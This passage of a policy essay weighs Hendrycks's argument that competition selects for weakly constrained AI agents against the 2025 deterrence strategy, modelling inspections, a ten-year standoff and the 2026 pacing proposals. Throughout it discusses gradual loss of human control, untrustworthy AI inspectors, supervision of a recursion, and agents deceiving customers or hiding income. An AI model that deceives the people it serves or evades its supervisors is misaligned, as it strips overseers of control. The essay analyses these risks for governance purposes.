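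Military agents need international rules most. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a government is unlikely to fine its own army for choosing an agent that wins, especially if its rivals accept no limits. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. But talks restrain armed forces only if they lead to limits that each side can check.

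## Whether the two arguments conflict, complement each other or cover different stages

Near the end of the 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues list six threats to national security and pair each with a part of their strategy.

| Threat | Response |
|---|---|
| Shifting basis of power | Competitiveness (domestic chip manufacturing) |
| Destabilizing superweapons | Deterrence |
| Terrorism | Nonproliferation |
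| Unleashed AI agents | Nonproliferation |
| Erosion of control | Competitiveness (forecasts and fiduciary duties) |
| Loss of control over a recursion | Deterrence |

They therefore reserve deterrence for dangers that could arise suddenly from a single project, and do not claim that threats of sabotage would fix the problems markets create.

Competition causes the erosion of control, so forecasts do little to stop it. In 2023 Hendrycks gave the example of a fisher who knows the fish are about to run out but keeps fishing, because stopping one boat would save almost no fish. A company with an accurate forecast of society's dependence on AI is in the same position. Forecasts would be more useful to a legislature, which can restrain every company at once.

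Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that automation will reduce people's control over particular decisions, and they hope to preserve control over "pivotal" ones. But in their own account, people lose control through many small decisions, none of which would look pivotal to the person making it.

### Cooperation against competition

The two papers conflict if competition favors harmful agents and governments should compete harder. In 2023, Hendrycks wanted cooperation to end competitive pressure. In 2025, he and his co-authors dismissed a voluntary halt and urged states to build up their chips, drones and use of AI. A government that followed the later advice would add to the pressure that the earlier paper warned about.

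The best evidence for this reading is in an appendix to the 2025 paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to measure progress on each part of their strategy. For deterrence, a government could count the critical software flaws that would let it disable a major AI project. For economic strength, it could track the percentage of advanced chips made domestically and the percentage of GDP that comes from AI. They suggest no measure for the erosion of control. An economy that had handed most of its decisions to agents would probably score very well on the GDP measure, so officials could mistake the loss of control for success.

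However, the papers differ less on cooperation than this suggests. Hendrycks wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. The American aviation regulator approves each new aircraft design before it enters service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years while airlines went on competing. So although he asked for an end to competitive pressure, his example shows competition within strict limits. In 2025, he and his co-authors dismissed a halt that nobody could verify or enforce, but they support inspections, joint off-switches and, eventually, a shared project.

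The selection-pressure argument still conflicts with the competitiveness part of the strategy. A government could threaten to sabotage foreign recursions without pressing its own companies and armed forces to adopt agents as fast as possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reply that such a government would fall behind. That may be true, but it would be equally true if nobody had proposed MAIM.

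### From threats to inspections

The papers could also complement each other. In 2023 Hendrycks asked for cooperation without explaining in much detail why rivals would agree to it. He did observe that an outside danger can lead individuals to set aside their differences, and threats of sabotage might make the danger of AI concrete enough to have that effect. The same threats give governments a reason to admit inspectors. Governments can then use the inspectors and their procedures to enforce other agreements, perhaps including some on deployed agents.

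Hendrycks and Khoja defend the first part of this chain. They doubt that states will hurry to build verification systems "without a strong cause", and expect wary rivals to reject any halt unless they can detect and stop cheating.

A simple game shows how threats and inspections could work together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs of an AI race as its advocates see them. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach little meaning to the exact numbers, and they think the game misdescribes the real situation because racing is so dangerous even for the winner.

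Suppose the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5. A country that expects its rival to hold back then gets 3 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it holds back. But if it expects its rival to race, it gets 0 from holding back and 0.5 from racing, so it races. The threat makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. Inspections can settle those expectations, but they wouldn't be enough alone either, because without the threat racing would still have the higher payoff.

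The last step, from inspecting research to regulating deployment, is much less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that inspects a facility's code and commands on-site and reports only whether the facility is complying, because a human inspector might learn or leak secrets. The report might cover only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. It would reassure a rival government, but it would not show whether the agents running there were deceiving customers or hiding income from the tax office.

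Inspections have expanded before, but only from counting some missiles to counting others. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the 1991 START treaty extended such visits to long-range weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. Inspectors of deployed agents would have to judge how millions of copies behave under instructions that users can change in a minute.

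Most rules for deployed agents can be enforced without foreign inspectors. Companies in the same market may also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by switching to the agent that cuts corners, but changing their payoffs takes a court rather than a foreign saboteur.

Military agents are the important exception, since they need limits that rivals can check. These checks would be easier to negotiate if inspectors already had access to a rival's data centers and officials already knew each other from talks about recursion. The two arguments complement each other best for military agents, though an army would probably guard its weapons software even more closely than a company guards its models.

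### Sudden and gradual dangers

On the remaining reading, the two papers address different problems. Deterrence delays a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory, while selection slowly changes the agents that people already use. Deterrence can then succeed completely without weakening Hendrycks's earlier argument.

Hendrycks drew a similar distinction in an appendix to the 2023 paper, which contrasts his evolutionary view with an older picture of AI risk. In the older picture, the only AI that matters is "inside the top lab's server room", and the danger is that it gets loose and suddenly wipes people out. In the evolutionary view, many agents act in the world at once, and the danger is that people gradually become a second-class species. MAIM is a response to something close to the older picture, since its targets are the server rooms.

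Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also support this reading. They list takeover by a misaligned AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to obedient AIs as separate catastrophic risks. The risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the others, and some could occur long after the first human-level AI. By the same reasoning, a government that prevents one of these catastrophes has little reason to worry less about the others.

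The two stages overlap. Companies are choosing among agents now, years before any recursion that deterrence might prevent, and they would continue during a standoff. The two processes also affect each other. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and present safeguards are not very reliable. The AIs that take that first step will probably descend from models that companies trained to sell. If years of competition have rewarded models that finish tasks by any means, a recursion would start from those models.

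### A fast recursion in one laboratory

If a single company automated its research and reached superintelligence in six months, users who reviewed their agents monthly would go through six replacement cycles. In the worked example, weakly constrained agents would go from 10% of the market to 13% in that time. Selection by customers would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend on whether the recursion went ahead and whether anyone could control it.

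Deterrence is the more important argument in this scenario, provided that a rival notices in time. The papers do not seriously conflict here, because six months is too short for a national policy of rapid adoption to make much difference. The view that they complement each other fits this scenario poorly, since governments could hardly negotiate and build an inspection system in six months and would need to have one already.

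Hendrycks's evolutionary argument would still apply inside the laboratory, where thousands of AIs would be designing, copying and discarding their successors. But this selection would not involve a market, and a rule about what companies may sell would not cover it.

### Slow diffusion without a recursion

If AI research never becomes fully autonomous, models could improve steadily and companies and ministries could hand more work to agents each year without any project crossing the line that would provoke sabotage. There would then be nothing for MAIM to deter, though a government might conclude that it had worked.

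Rendall and colleagues note that slow development could give states and societies time to adapt. That is plausible for laws and schools, but it is less reassuring about selection among deployed agents, because slow development could also give selection more time to work.

The papers conflict most seriously in this scenario. With no recursion to prevent, the 2025 strategy leaves the great powers mostly with competitiveness, which encourages the adoption that the 2023 paper warns about. The complementary reading also fails, because governments accept inspections out of fear of a recursion, and here that fear would fade. A good outcome would have to come from domestic penalties, insurance and courts.

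### Ten years of deterrence

In the hardest case, which combines the other two, rivals deter a recursion for ten years while agents take over most economic decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want a standoff to last for decades and hope it will end in a slow, jointly supervised recursion whose benefits the countries would share. But people might not be able to supervise that recursion if agents were already making most economic decisions.

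Supervision would be demanding even if every agent were honest. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that developers adjust the AIs' values, isolate them from the outside world and monitor them continuously, with AIs checking one another's code. Thorough human review would be the last safeguard, and it would limit the recursion to human speed. Such review requires people who can understand the work and a government that can order a halt, and both might be missing after agents had made most decisions for ten years.

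The supervisors would need AI inspectors, and selection makes those inspectors harder to trust. The table extends the worked example, with its starting share of 10%, over 120 monthly cycles. The last column gives the chance that at least two of three inspectors are weakly constrained if the supervisors pick them at random from the agents.

| Advantage of weakly constrained agents per cycle | Their share after ten years | Chance that they form a majority of three inspectors |
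|---|---|---|
| −2% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 27% | 18% |
| 3% | 79% | 89% |
| 5% | 97% | Over 99% |

At the start of the ten years, the chance would have been about 3%. No government would choose its inspectors at random, and it could commission some that had never competed in a market. But it would still have to recognize a trustworthy inspector, and people would be losing that ability. It could protect the ability by paying a permanent staff of human researchers to keep doing the work themselves, much as airlines make pilots practice flying without the autopilot, although the staff would look wasteful until the recursion began.

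How much the ten-year delay helps depends on what governments do with it, and they gain little if they wait to act until the standoff is nearly over. Suppose weakly constrained agents have a 5% advantage until a law turns it into a 2% disadvantage. If the law takes effect after two years, these agents end the decade with 5% of the market. They end with 38% if it takes effect after five years and 88% if it takes effect after eight.

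Advocates of racing also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, that slowing AI down slows safety research, because that research depends on having more capable AI to study and to help with the work. This is a stronger argument against a complete halt than against MAIM, which would rule out a recursion but let ordinary development continue, so safety researchers would still get better models every year, though less suddenly.

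On balance, ten years of deterrence would be far better than a recursion that nobody could control. But if people gradually lost control during those years, the standoff would have delayed the shared recursion until nobody could supervise it. Only rules on deployment could prevent that, and deterrence does not supply them.

### What the pacing proposals of 2026 would limit

Several proposals in 2026 were meant to slow AI by agreement instead of by threat. The best known is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published in July. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signers and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

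The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

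The statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, supports part of Hendrycks's 2023 argument. It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These employees have seen that pressure from the inside, so their agreement is some evidence for it, although it also gives their employers an excuse for not slowing down. But the statement is about the speed of automated research, and it would be compatible with a market in which the least scrupulous agents won every customer.

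In September, three state lawmakers made a similar choice in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). They had led the work on what they consider the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They called coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, and asked the companies to work together without waiting for governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect such an arrangement to fail unless each company could check on the others.

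Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he proposed five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

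The speed limit is the part most relevant to MAIM. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a recursion produced a new generation every 30 days without a wait, five generations would take about five months. They would take about seven months with Anthropic's wait and 15 to 20 months with the one Amodei wants in law. Rivals would have much longer to notice the recursion, and the developer would have a regular opportunity to stop.

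Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the plan as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint.

Amodei's plan would affect deployment only indirectly. Tests and audits could find a model that breaks its rules before customers can buy it, which would reduce the number of weakly constrained agents on sale. The speed limit applies to a model's use in research, so a developer could presumably sell the model during the wait. The five principles would not stop a customer from preferring the less scrupulous of two agents that both passed the tests.

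In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead, which is a good reason for governments to set the terms but does not show that the terms are wrong. Karpf also observes that regulation shapes what markets reward. Lawmakers could apply this to deployed agents by making it expensive to profit from the agents' violations, instead of relying on a slowdown in research to improve the agents.

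Two diplomatic initiatives in November were broader but less detailed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which The Next Web described in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

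| Proposal | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools to slow automated research, but no limit yet | Not addressed |
| Amodei's principles | A wait of 60 to 90 days, plus tests and audits | Indirect, through tests and audits |
| Guterres's call | Possible, depending on the framework | Possible, depending on the framework |
| Paris Call | Outside testing in some cases | Warnings about serious incidents |

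The proposals with the most specific limits thus focus on development, as MAIM does. This is understandable, since a few companies build frontier models and millions of customers use them. Of the four, Guterres's call leaves the most room for rules on both development and use, but only because governments have not yet written the framework.

The incident warnings in the Paris Call could help deter violations during deployment. If they doubled the chance of detecting a violation, a penalty half as large would be enough to deter it. But someone would still have to impose the penalty, so the warnings would help most in countries whose courts already punish such violations.
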